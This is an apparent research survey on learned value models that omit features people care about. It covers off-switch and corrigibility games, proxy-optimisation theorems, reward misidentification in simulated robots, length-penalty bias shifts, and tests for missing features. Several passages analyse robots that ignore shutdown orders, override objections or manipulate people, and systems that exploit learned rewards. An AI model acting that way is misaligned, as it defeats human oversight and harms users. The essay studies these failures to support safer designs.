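The figure of 0.9 comes from a policy in which the human orders the safe action first, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty robot earns 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.

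The theorem that A is never negative requires a correct posterior, so it doesn't apply to the faulty robot. Carey's game proves that a value-learning robot can be impossible to correct, but its numbers are chosen to show this. If the loss from the bad outcome were less than 29 instead of 50, the human could come out ahead even without a button. A sign error is also a cruder fault than a missing feature, but the two have similar effects on a particular decision. Our assistant scores the intrusive plan at +4 when its true value is -8, and it has enough data supporting that score to disregard an order.

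A second example shows how the first-order test can fail. A human repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats the two as a single action and always carries out the worse one. The robot therefore records the human ordering the same action every time, which its model predicts perfectly. It passes the test and keeps taking the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.

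A person watching the first ten rounds would see the robot do the wrong thing each time. The test doesn't use that information, because it compares the robot's predictions with its own record of the orders. Our assistant has a related problem distinguishing plans that differ only in disclosure.

Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on the prior, the reward formula and the list of actions all being free of serious errors. The paper proposes a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else the system does. Engineers could rigorously check the code of such a module, which they could not do for a whole value model. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a slight incentive to keep it, even when the system's values are wrong. Carey considers this feasible but doesn't supply a design.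 It is difficult because a system can avoid an override that works, as the robot that goes round the button does.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a further example in which the error lies in the robot's model of the person. The robot can manipulate a human in a way that may distort what they say they want. If it models the distortion correctly, it can infer what they want from what they say and score more than 2/3 on average. If it models the distortion incorrectly, it scores -2/3. A robot that doesn't manipulate the human and does as they say scores 2/3 under either model.

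### Later work

No later study appears to have repeated the simulations with missing and extra features or extended them to correlated features, although Milli and colleagues published a notebook that reproduces all of their experiments. The main result therefore comes from one simulated setting, with linear values, independent features and one kind of learner. The calculations above give an effect in the same direction and suggest that its size depends heavily on how much the missing features matter and how often the person errs.

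Recent work on robot disobedience is mostly about when a robot should refuse an order because it knows more than the person giving it. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog that can recognise harmful actions when its handler cannot. The dog's best strategy is to refuse only the harmful orders, but the model gives it perfect knowledge of harm, which our assistant lacks. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents a simulated environment for testing how robots refuse unsafe commands and how refusals affect people's trust. Neither study varies the features in a learned value model.

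*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot can be impossible to correct in the short term even when nothing is missing from its hypothesis space. A person and a robot take turns building one of two block shapes, and the robot's hypothesis space contains both. At one stage, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants, but one of two equally good moves for the other shape. Seeing the person make that move can therefore at most double the robot's odds in favour of the right shape. If the robot starts with a 30% probability on the right shape, the move raises it to no more than 46%, and the robot finishes the wrong shape whatever the person does.

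The limit applies even if the robot believes the person never makes mistakes. It arises because the robot assumes people act as if working alone, so it doesn't consider that they might choose a move to tell it something. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative robot does expect this, and in the block task a single move is enough to correct it.

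## What happens when an incomplete value model is optimised

A system that acts on a value model searches for plans itself and carries out the one with the highest score. This search can make a model that tested well dangerous, because the highest-scoring plans are often unlike the plans in the test.

Searching through many plans does no harm as long as the correlation seen in training holds. Suppose all plans cost the same, and disclosure still falls by half a unit, on average, for each unit of time saved. Then the learned weight of 2.5 correctly predicts the average value of plans that save any given amount of time. The assistant can pick the plan it rates highest out of a thousand and, on average, get the value it predicted.

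Now suppose that one plan in a hundred takes a shortcut, saving five units of time by disclosing four extra units of data. The assistant scores such a plan at 12.5, but its true value is 5 - 12 = -7. The table shows what happens as the assistant chooses from more plans.

| Plans to choose from | Chance of choosing a shortcut | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value | Average true value without shortcuts |
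|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | -0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 10.2 | -2.1 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 12.5 | -7 | 8.1 |

A test on randomly chosen plans would give little warning, since the shortcuts could lower the share of correct verdicts by at most one percentage point. Correcting the biased weight wouldn't stop the assistant from choosing the shortcut, because when all plans cost the same, a weight of 1 on time ranks them in the same order as a weight of 2.5.

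### When attributes compete for the same resources

We put the shortcuts into that example by hand. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an optimiser is bound to find similar shortcuts.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each one. (Something the person wants less of, such as disclosure, is represented by its opposite, privacy.) The attributes share limited resources, so some combinations are impossible, and raising any attribute uses more of those resources. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with J of the attributes (J < L) and ignores the others. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

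If the world settles into a final state as a robot optimises a proxy, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

This doesn't show any harm, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable. An example with two attributes shows how harm can arise. Suppose the user cares about time saved, T, and privacy, P, which can total at most 4. The user's utility is -(½)^T - (½)^P, so each extra unit of an attribute halves the user's dissatisfaction with that attribute, and each lost unit doubles it. The assistant maximises T alone.

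| Time saved | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 4 | -1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | -0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | -1.06 |
| 6 | -2 | -4.02 |
| 8 | -4 | -16.00 |

The first two units of time are a good trade, because the user starts with plenty of privacy. After that, each unit of time is worth less and the user misses each unit of privacy more. The final result depends on how far privacy can fall. If it can't go below 0, the user ends up exactly as well off as at the start, but if it can fall to -4, the user ends up far worse off.

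The main theorem generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy completely will push utility below that level if an ignored attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of J attributes and every continuous proxy that rises with them, so even perfect weights on the included attributes do not prevent it.

The theorem requires that, for every level of the person's utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough move in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without compactness, a robot can completely optimise some proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

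Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Under two further technical assumptions, the set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows.

The constant weights in our running example don't meet the theorem's condition. If gaining a unit of time means losing more than a third of a unit of privacy, an assistant that maximises time harms its user from the first step. If it means losing less, the user benefits indefinitely. The learned weight on time changed sign at the same threshold. Under the theorem's condition, by contrast, even a trade that benefits the user at first eventually harms them.

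Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy covers only two of the four. Whichever two the designer picks, the system eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start. In the case they plot in detail, the designer's utility rises at first, so a designer who checked early would have seen an improvement.

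The theorem describes the end point of complete optimisation, so we can't infer from it how soon the harm begins. It also involves no learning, and so no omitted-variable bias. An omitted feature can bias the learned weights through its correlations in the training data. Even if someone corrects the weights, the omission can still cause the harm the theorem describes when a system acts on the model.

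### Ways to avoid the loss

The simplest remedy is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that its proxy ignores. If these attributes stay at their starting values, and the proxy matches the person's utility at those values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But the robot must then hold constant many things that nobody has listed for it.

The person can also step in at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This isn't enough by itself because, before the person reacts, a robot could destroy a lot of privacy for a tiny gain in time. The only safe policy against such a robot is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an ignored attribute only when this helps to raise the proxy.

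If the robot is efficient, the person can guarantee that small changes increase utility by building the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. In our two-attribute example, time's sensitivity starts out 16 times as high as privacy's, so the user can safely let the assistant pursue time for a while. The guarantee ends when both attributes reach 2 and their sensitivities are equal. In this example that is the best possible state, but with more attributes the guarantee can end earlier. Combining the two remedies does better. If the robot holds everything else constant and the person always gives it the most and least sensitive attributes to trade off, the process converges on the best state.

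These guarantees hold only if the person notices what is happening to the ignored attributes and reacts faster than the robot changes the world. The robot must also leave the person's control intact. Our assistant might not, because after enough training its incentive to defer, D, is negative whenever it allows for human error.

### Three faults that can look alike

The theorem concerns a model that omits a feature people value, such as disclosure in our running example. Experiments on learned rewards often involve two other faults. All three faults can leave a model accurate on familiar data and wrong elsewhere, but they have different causes and remedies.

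A spurious included feature is one that the model represents and that predicts people's choices in the training data, even though people don't care about it. Suppose our assistant recorded both disclosure and whether a plan used a phone app. If app-based plans usually disclosed less, the assistant might learn to favour apps. Removing the app feature would fix this, as would collecting plans in which app use and disclosure vary separately.

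Prompts and choices are confounded when something about the person, or about how the data were collected, affects both what people ask for and which option they pick. Suppose an assistant's privacy-conscious users mostly ask for medical appointments and choose discreet plans, while its other users mostly ask for restaurant bookings and choose quick ones. The assistant could learn that discretion matters for appointments but not for dinner, and then mishandle a private person's dinner booking. Recording how much each plan discloses would not fix this. The designer would need to know which kind of user was choosing, or to assign requests to users at random.

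By the omitted-variable formula, a model that omits a feature people value can put weight on an included feature that nobody cares about. We therefore can't tell from a spurious weight alone whether the model could have represented the real reason for people's preferences.

### Robots that passed the test and failed the task

Before 2022, most evidence that learned rewards fail when a system optimises them was anecdotal. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* tested this systematically on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. For each task, the experimenters wrote a true reward and used it to label 52,326 pairs of movements. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a robot by trial and error to maximise the model's score. They trained a second robot on the true reward for comparison,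 and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave a higher score to the robot that had failed than to the one trained on the true reward, so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures. On the reaching task, the failed robot scored 45.0 and the other 3.4, although their true rewards were -42.7 and -5.6. The failed robots had found movements that the reward model rated highly and that were rare or absent in its training data.

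The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model correctly ranked folding the arm below reaching the target, but gave a very high score to folding and spinning together. In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

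In these runs, the models received everything they needed to work out the true reward. To test the effect of spurious features, the researchers removed "distractors" from the reaching task, such as joint angles and angular velocities, which have no bearing on the true reward. Performance improved drastically when they removed all the distractors and worsened almost linearly as they left more in, but test accuracy improved only slightly with all of them gone. Across the paper's experiments, validation accuracy predicted performance poorly, and some models with over 99% test accuracy still produced bad behaviour.

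This result can be reconciled with the simulations by Milli and colleagues, in which extra features did no lasting harm. Their extra features were random numbers unrelated to anything the person cared about, and the robot chose from a new random set of actions each time. Here the distractors were correlated with the preferences, and the robot could push them to extreme values. An extra feature is therefore safer when it varies independently in the data and the system has little control over it.

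The same paper also studied missing valued features, which it calls partial observability, and lists them among the conditions that can make a learned reward worse. The hidden food particles described earlier are an example. The paper's experiments therefore cover two of the three faults, and the detailed figures above are evidence about features that were present.

### When a labeller's aim shapes the question

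In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's study of the confounder, reward models failed on unfamiliar combinations of prompt and objective. The study's design shows how much of this failure a better model could prevent.

The data came from HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset of preferences between answers, which has two parts. In one part, labellers wrote requests for help and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was less harmful. The labeller's objective therefore influenced both the prompt and the choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels so that every pair of answers had a judgement under each objective.

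Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the added labels to vary the strength of the confounding. They built six training sets of 30,000 examples, in which the objective matched the type of prompt in 50% to 100% of cases. At 50% the two are unrelated, and at 100% the data are like the original set. All three reward models received the labeller's objective and a numerical summary of the text from the same language model:

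- The base model combined the objective and the text in a single network.
- The two-headed model processed the text first, then used a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the objective from the processed text. Training rewarded the main model for making this guess fail, which encouraged it to discard information about the type of prompt.

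The table gives accuracy on new examples, averaged over five seeds. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training examples where objective and prompt match | Mismatched tests: base | Two-headed | Adversarial | Matched tests: base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
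| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

As the confounding grew stronger, every model got better at the matched tests and worse at the mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would have seen an improvement. The adversarial model reduced the damage when the training data contained some mismatched examples, and it beat the base model by three points when 10% of the data was mismatched. With no mismatched examples, it did worst of the three models on the mismatched tests, so a better architecture does not remove the need for informative examples.

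The experiment was easier for the models than real data would be, because it gave them the labeller's objective, which real datasets usually omit. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to labellers at random and asking them why they chose as they did. Random assignment removes the correlation between objective and prompt, though hidden differences between labellers would remain.

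No system optimised these reward models, so the study shows only that they fail when the mix of cases changes, as it can under optimisation.

The earlier experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following had none of the three faults, because both qualities mattered to the simulated labellers and the text contained evidence of both. Instead, few pairs were informative, meaning that the better answer on one quality was the worse answer on the other. If differences between answers are normally distributed and the two qualities have a correlation of 0.9, only about 14% of pairs are informative.

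### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the natural fix for a spurious feature, subtracting its influence, can replace one fault with another.

Reward models often favour long answers, so developers commonly deduct points for length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to maximise the score of a larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps.

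| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

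The penalty cut the average length by a sixth, as the developer would have wanted. It also made the model wrong more often on open questions, and more confident. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence changed little, so the penalty caused both effects. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With the larger penalty, the 95% interval for open-question accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% without a penalty. At a penalty of 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The experiment also used only one reward model, one language model and one set of prompts.

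Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to pressure shifting from length to expressed confidence, both spurious features included in the reward model. A length penalty discourages the qualifications that make an answer longer, and other research has found that reward models tend to favour confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the penalty may also have reduced accuracy in some other way.

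Length is also correlated with other spurious features, such as flattery. In 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. Penalising length could therefore encourage flattery, although tests found no significant change in the trained model's tendency to give in to a user's pushback.

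### Why an audit on fixed examples can't settle the matter

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set is always enough to determine whether the correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. This is true even if the score uses the true reward of every answer in the set.

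The proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Only quality has true value, but the reward model gives each a weight of 1. The correction removes length from the reward. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit set, so the correction looks perfect.

The effect of the corrected reward depends on the language model that the developer trains with it. Training penalises the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. If the features of its answers are normally distributed with variance 1, and the penalty has strength 1, rewarding length raises the average of every other feature by that feature's correlation with length, and removing the reward lowers the average by the same correlation. The proof compares four starting models that differ only in these correlations.

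| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The bias is repaired |
| 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence changes too |
| 0.5 | slightly above 0 | -0.5 | slightly below 0 | The bias moves elsewhere and quality falls |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | -0.5 | The correction removes something useful |

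Every row uses the same audit set, reward model and correction, so any score computed from them is the same too. Adding examples or features to the audit wouldn't help, because the rows differ in their starting model.

"Moves elsewhere" describes the third row only loosely, because confidence falls there. The paper's definition counts any change in another spurious feature, whether up or down. The fall doesn't weaken the theorem, because confidence would rise if length and confidence had a correlation of -0.5.

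The theorem shows that audit scores can fail, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 with how well a system did after optimising them. The proof also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, a developer can reweight them to estimate what training will do, though the estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

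A published correction can remove a bias measured across all prompts but worsen it among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers a system compares when choosing one. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method that Huang and colleagues had designed to remove length bias on five reward models. Across all prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation became stronger for three of the four newer reward models on general instructions, and for all four on arithmetic problems. When one of these models picked the best of 64 answers to each arithmetic problem, the correction lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. A different correction improved results on general instructions for four of the five reward models, so the failure depends on the method and the model.

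In a survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Five showed worse results in at least one setting, two of them only in new tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran. Twelve reported better results after optimisation but did not measure enough other features to rule out a shift. The remaining 13 did not isolate the effect of the correction on an optimised system. Most of these methods may work well, but the published tests don't show that they do.

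Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer would have enough evidence after optimising one system with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then comparing their outputs on true value and on every other spurious feature that might have changed. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and repeating the comparison with two different starting models.

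This can show only that the bias has not moved to a feature on the list. A missing valued feature is harder to catch, because developers can detect the omission only if their measure of true value includes that feature. If the developers of our assistant measured true value as time saved minus money spent, they could follow the whole procedure and still approve a system that disclosed more data each time its score improved.

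## Testing whether a value model has left something out

A developer who doesn't know that disclosure matters can't check for it directly, but the user's reactions to disclosure still leave traces in the data. The user may give orders that seem to make no sense, or rate two plans differently when they look identical in the assistant's records. The first-order test looks for orders that no set of weights can explain. It gives only a yes or no for each order, though, and a model with many features nearly always passes.

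### Input that no hypothesis explains

Our assistant overestimated its user's noise because it had no other way to account for reactions to disclosure. Bobu and colleagues base a test on this effect. Their robot infers the human's noise level together with the weights and treats a high estimate as a sign that its model may be missing something.

The robot keeps a probability b(w, β) for each combination of weights w and noise level β. When a person gives an input u, such as an order or a push, the robot updates every combination by Bayes' rule:

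$$b'(w,\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid w,\beta)\; b(w,\beta)}{\sum_{w',\beta'} P(u \mid w',\beta')\; b(w',\beta')} \qquad\text{with}\qquad P(u \mid w,\beta) = \frac{e^{V_w(u)/\beta}}{\sum_{u'} e^{V_w(u')/\beta}}$$

Here V_w(u) is the value, under weights w, of the outcome of input u, and u' ranges over everything the person could have done instead. Bobu and colleagues use the inverse of β and call it situational confidence, so a high noise level here corresponds to low confidence in their paper. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1 because people's choices don't determine its scale.

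Suppose our assistant's user orders one of three plans that cost the same and save -1, 0 and 1 units of time compared with the usual plan. The assistant considers weights of +1 and -1 on time and noise levels of 0.25 and 4, and starts with all four combinations equally likely. If the user orders the fastest plan, the probability that the weight is +1 rises from 50% to 85%. If the user instead orders the middle plan because it discloses the least, the order has a probability of 1.8% at the low noise level and 33% at the high one, whichever weight is correct. The two weights therefore stay at 50% each, but the probability of the high noise level rises from 50% to 95%, which gives the assistant some evidence that it doesn't understand the order.

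Bobu and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could give weight to efficient movement, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from a laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights and nine noise levels.

After a simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the robot assigned the most probability to the right weights and the lowest noise level. After a real person's less exact demonstration, it still favoured the right weights, but with a somewhat higher noise level. The third demonstration was also perfect, but its aim was to keep the cup away from the person's body, and the robot had no feature for that. The robot spread probability almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated it on the highest noise level.

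Twelve people then guided the arm by hand. When they tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had little confidence in any weights, and combining all twelve demonstrations lowered its confidence further.

### Learning less from pushes the robot can't explain

The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to react to a push while it is moving. For this case, Bobu and colleagues compare the push with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. If a person pushes mostly sideways, when a gentler downward push would have had the same effect on the distance to the table, they were probably trying to change something else. From this comparison the robot estimates p, the probability that its features explain the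 push, and uses p to scale its learning:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \alpha\, p\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

Φ lists the features of the robot's path with and without the push, and α is the step size. The equation has a minus sign because the weights measure costs. If p is 1, the robot learns in the usual way, and if p is 0, it doesn't change its weights. To calibrate p, the researchers told 12 more people what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain.

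Another 12 people took part in the main user study. They corrected a robot that carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and left it out in another. Everyone worked with two versions of the robot, one that assumed a fixed noise level and one that estimated the level.

When the robot had the feature, the version that estimated the noise and the version that didn't finished about equally far from the desired behaviour (p = 0.9991). When the robot lacked the feature, the version that estimated the noise finished closer (p = 0.001), and its weights moved around less during learning (p = 0.0025). Participants also noticed less unintended learning with this version (p = 0.0046). They saw no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted, which makes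 sense because the method stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't supply the missing feature.

The effect on deference depends on what the robot does after it finds an input it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while an assistive robot could dismiss the correction and carry on with its task. Dismissal is reasonable for an accidental nudge, but if the person meant the push as a veto, the robot would be overriding an objection that could have revealed the gap in its model. The test doesn't show which of these happened and, as Bobu and colleagues point out, it can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people act.

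### When a good fit hides a large bias

The test also works badly when a recorded feature is correlated with the missing one. In another version of the cup task, people started from a different position, so some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. A single path of this kind was enough to make the robot confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and the robot correctly remained unsure after those demonstrations.

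In the running example, we can calculate how the apparent noise changes as the correlation between time and disclosure gets stronger.

| Correlation of time with disclosure | Learned weight on time (true weight +1) | Apparent noise, as a standard deviation (true noise 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| -0.5 (the running example) | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| -0.9 | 3.70 | 1.65 |
| -0.99 | 3.97 | 1.09 |

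The apparent noise is highest when the learned weight is correct and almost normal when the weight is four times too large. A model can therefore fit people's input well despite being badly biased, or fit it poorly despite having the right weights on the features it records. Either way, the assistant's model leaves out disclosure, so the assistant would misjudge the intrusive plan.

A missing feature is harder to detect in a more expressive model. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. In a rich hypothesis space, some hypothesis may always explain the input, and the robot then mistakes a missing feature for slight noise. One demonstration can't reveal the problem, but many varied ones might, because a single wrong hypothesis would have to explain them all. Their experiments used only a few features, whereas a neural reward model is about as expressive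 as a value model can be.

The test can also suggest that a feature is missing when it isn't. People who were asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once and keeping it there. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, and it took all twelve demonstrations to identify the feature's weight clearly.

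A noise estimate is also hard to interpret on its own. An estimate of 2.78 could come from a careful user and a model with a missing feature, or from a careless user and a complete model. A developer can tell which by having the user rate some pairs of plans twice, far enough apart that the user doesn't remember the first rating. Two ratings of the same pair differ only because of the user's own noise, which has a variance of 1. The assistant's prediction errors would have the same variance if the model were complete, but their variance is 7.75.

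This check needs few ratings when the gap is that large, but it would need more at a correlation of -0.99, where the figures would be 1 and 1.18. A gap also doesn't identify the missing feature. It doesn't even prove that a feature is missing, because fitting a straight line to a curved effect of time would leave a gap too.

### Features that people demonstrate unevenly

Sometimes a feature is in the robot's model but people haven't shown how much they care about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell from this whether the person doesn't mind about the laptop or was too busy to control the distance.

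Their test uses the variance of each feature across the demonstrations:

$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\phi_{ij}-\bar\phi_i)^2$$

Here φ_ij is the value of feature i in demonstration j. The variance tends to be low if the person was controlling the feature and high if they weren't. "High" means different things for different features, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't control each one and record the variances that result. For every set S of features that the person might have neglected, the robot then calculates

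$$P(S \mid s^2) \;\propto\; P(S)\prod_{i \in S} P(s_i^2 \mid \text{neglected}) \prod_{i \notin S} P(s_i^2 \mid \text{controlled})$$

and picks the most probable set. It tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that attend to them. When it fits the weights, it relies on the first demonstrations for the features the person seemed to control, and on the new ones for the features it asked about.

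In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features, then up to five more demonstrations. Asking about the features the test picked out worked better than asking about random ones, whichever feature was neglected. It also worked better when two features were neglected, but how much better depended on the pair.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people taught a real robot. Before the extra demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the movement its current model rated best, or named the feature its model was uncertain about. Naming the feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. People who had only watched the robot's movement often misidentified the missing feature, which suggests that watching what a system does may not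 reveal what its value model has left out.

The improvement came largely from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without this weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the quality by 0.017, and when the researchers applied it in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The researchers had chosen the feature in advance, so the robot always named the right one. The study therefore tested whether people can act on a correct diagnosis. The evidence that the robot can make one comes from simulation.

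Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replace the extra demonstrations with questions that ask a person to choose between two movements. The robot sorts its features into well-demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant ones. It keeps what it has learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the questions whose answers it expects to be most informative, which are mostly about the neglected features.

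Across 20 simulated configurations, this method beat the standard way of choosing questions by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. In a study with 12 people, the new starting point and an explanation of what to attend to each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. This study also gave the robot the correct sorting. In simulation, a wrong diagnosis made the robot discard good information about a feature, so its estimate was worse until new answers made up for the loss.

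When people are asked to concentrate on one feature, their answers may not show how they trade it off against the others. Simulated people who answered by the neglected feature alone gave no information about this trade-off, and the learned reward improved for the first few questions and then got worse. Our assistant would learn that its user dislikes disclosure, but not how much time or money the user would give up to avoid it.

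The methods in both papers need a list of candidate features. If disclosure isn't on the list, the assistant can't calculate its variance or ask about it. A language model then removes candidates that seem irrelevant, and in the first paper its instructions are to reject any feature whose relevance is unclear. This filtering keeps the questions short, but it could remove exactly the kind of feature a designer would overlook.

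Correlation between features can also distort this test, because the test treats their variances as independent once the robot knows which features the person controlled. Suppose disclosure is on the assistant's list, but the user ignores it while demonstrating plans that all save the same amount of time. If the two features have a correlation of -0.9, holding time saved fixed cuts the variance of disclosure from 1 to 0.19. The user would seem to have controlled disclosure carefully, so the assistant might not ask about it.

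### Differences that a single score hides

A value model can leave out who is choosing and in what circumstances, as well as properties of the plans themselves, such as disclosure. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't available to the model. It proposes learning a distribution of values for each option instead of a single score. If the distribution is wide, people's judgements of that option probably depend on something missing from the model's data.

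One way to do this is to have the model output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option. If the values are normally distributed and vary independently, the probability that someone picks A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. The developer searches for the means and standard deviations that make the recorded choices most probable.

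Suppose our assistant serves many users, and a quick booking is worth +6 to half of them and -4 to the other half, who mind sharing their details. A model fitted to everyone's ratings scores the booking at +1 and ranks it above an alternative worth 0. A distributional model would also report a standard deviation of 5. A cautious assistant could then score each plan at its mean minus one standard deviation, which puts the booking at -4, and choose the alternative.

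Reward models for language models face the same problem when nobody records whether a labeller was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. *Distributional Preference Learning* says that hidden context contributes to failures such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. It recommends its method for detecting hidden context and for making choices that take the spread into account.

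For a single user who cares about disclosure, a distributional model could give the intrusive plan a score of +4 with a standard deviation of 2.6, the spread that comes from disclosure in training. As we calculated earlier, counting that spread as uncertainty keeps the assistant's incentive to defer, D, above 0.07 however much data it gets. This is an improvement, but a harmless plan with the same time and cost gets the same score and spread, so the spread indicates that something is missing but not which plans to worry about.

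When the spread differs between options, its pattern can suggest a cause. If half of the users give time a weight of 0 and half give it a weight of 2, the standard deviation is 1 for plans that differ by one unit of time and 2 for plans that differ by two. A developer who saw the spread grow with the difference in time would have good reason to suspect that users weight time differently.

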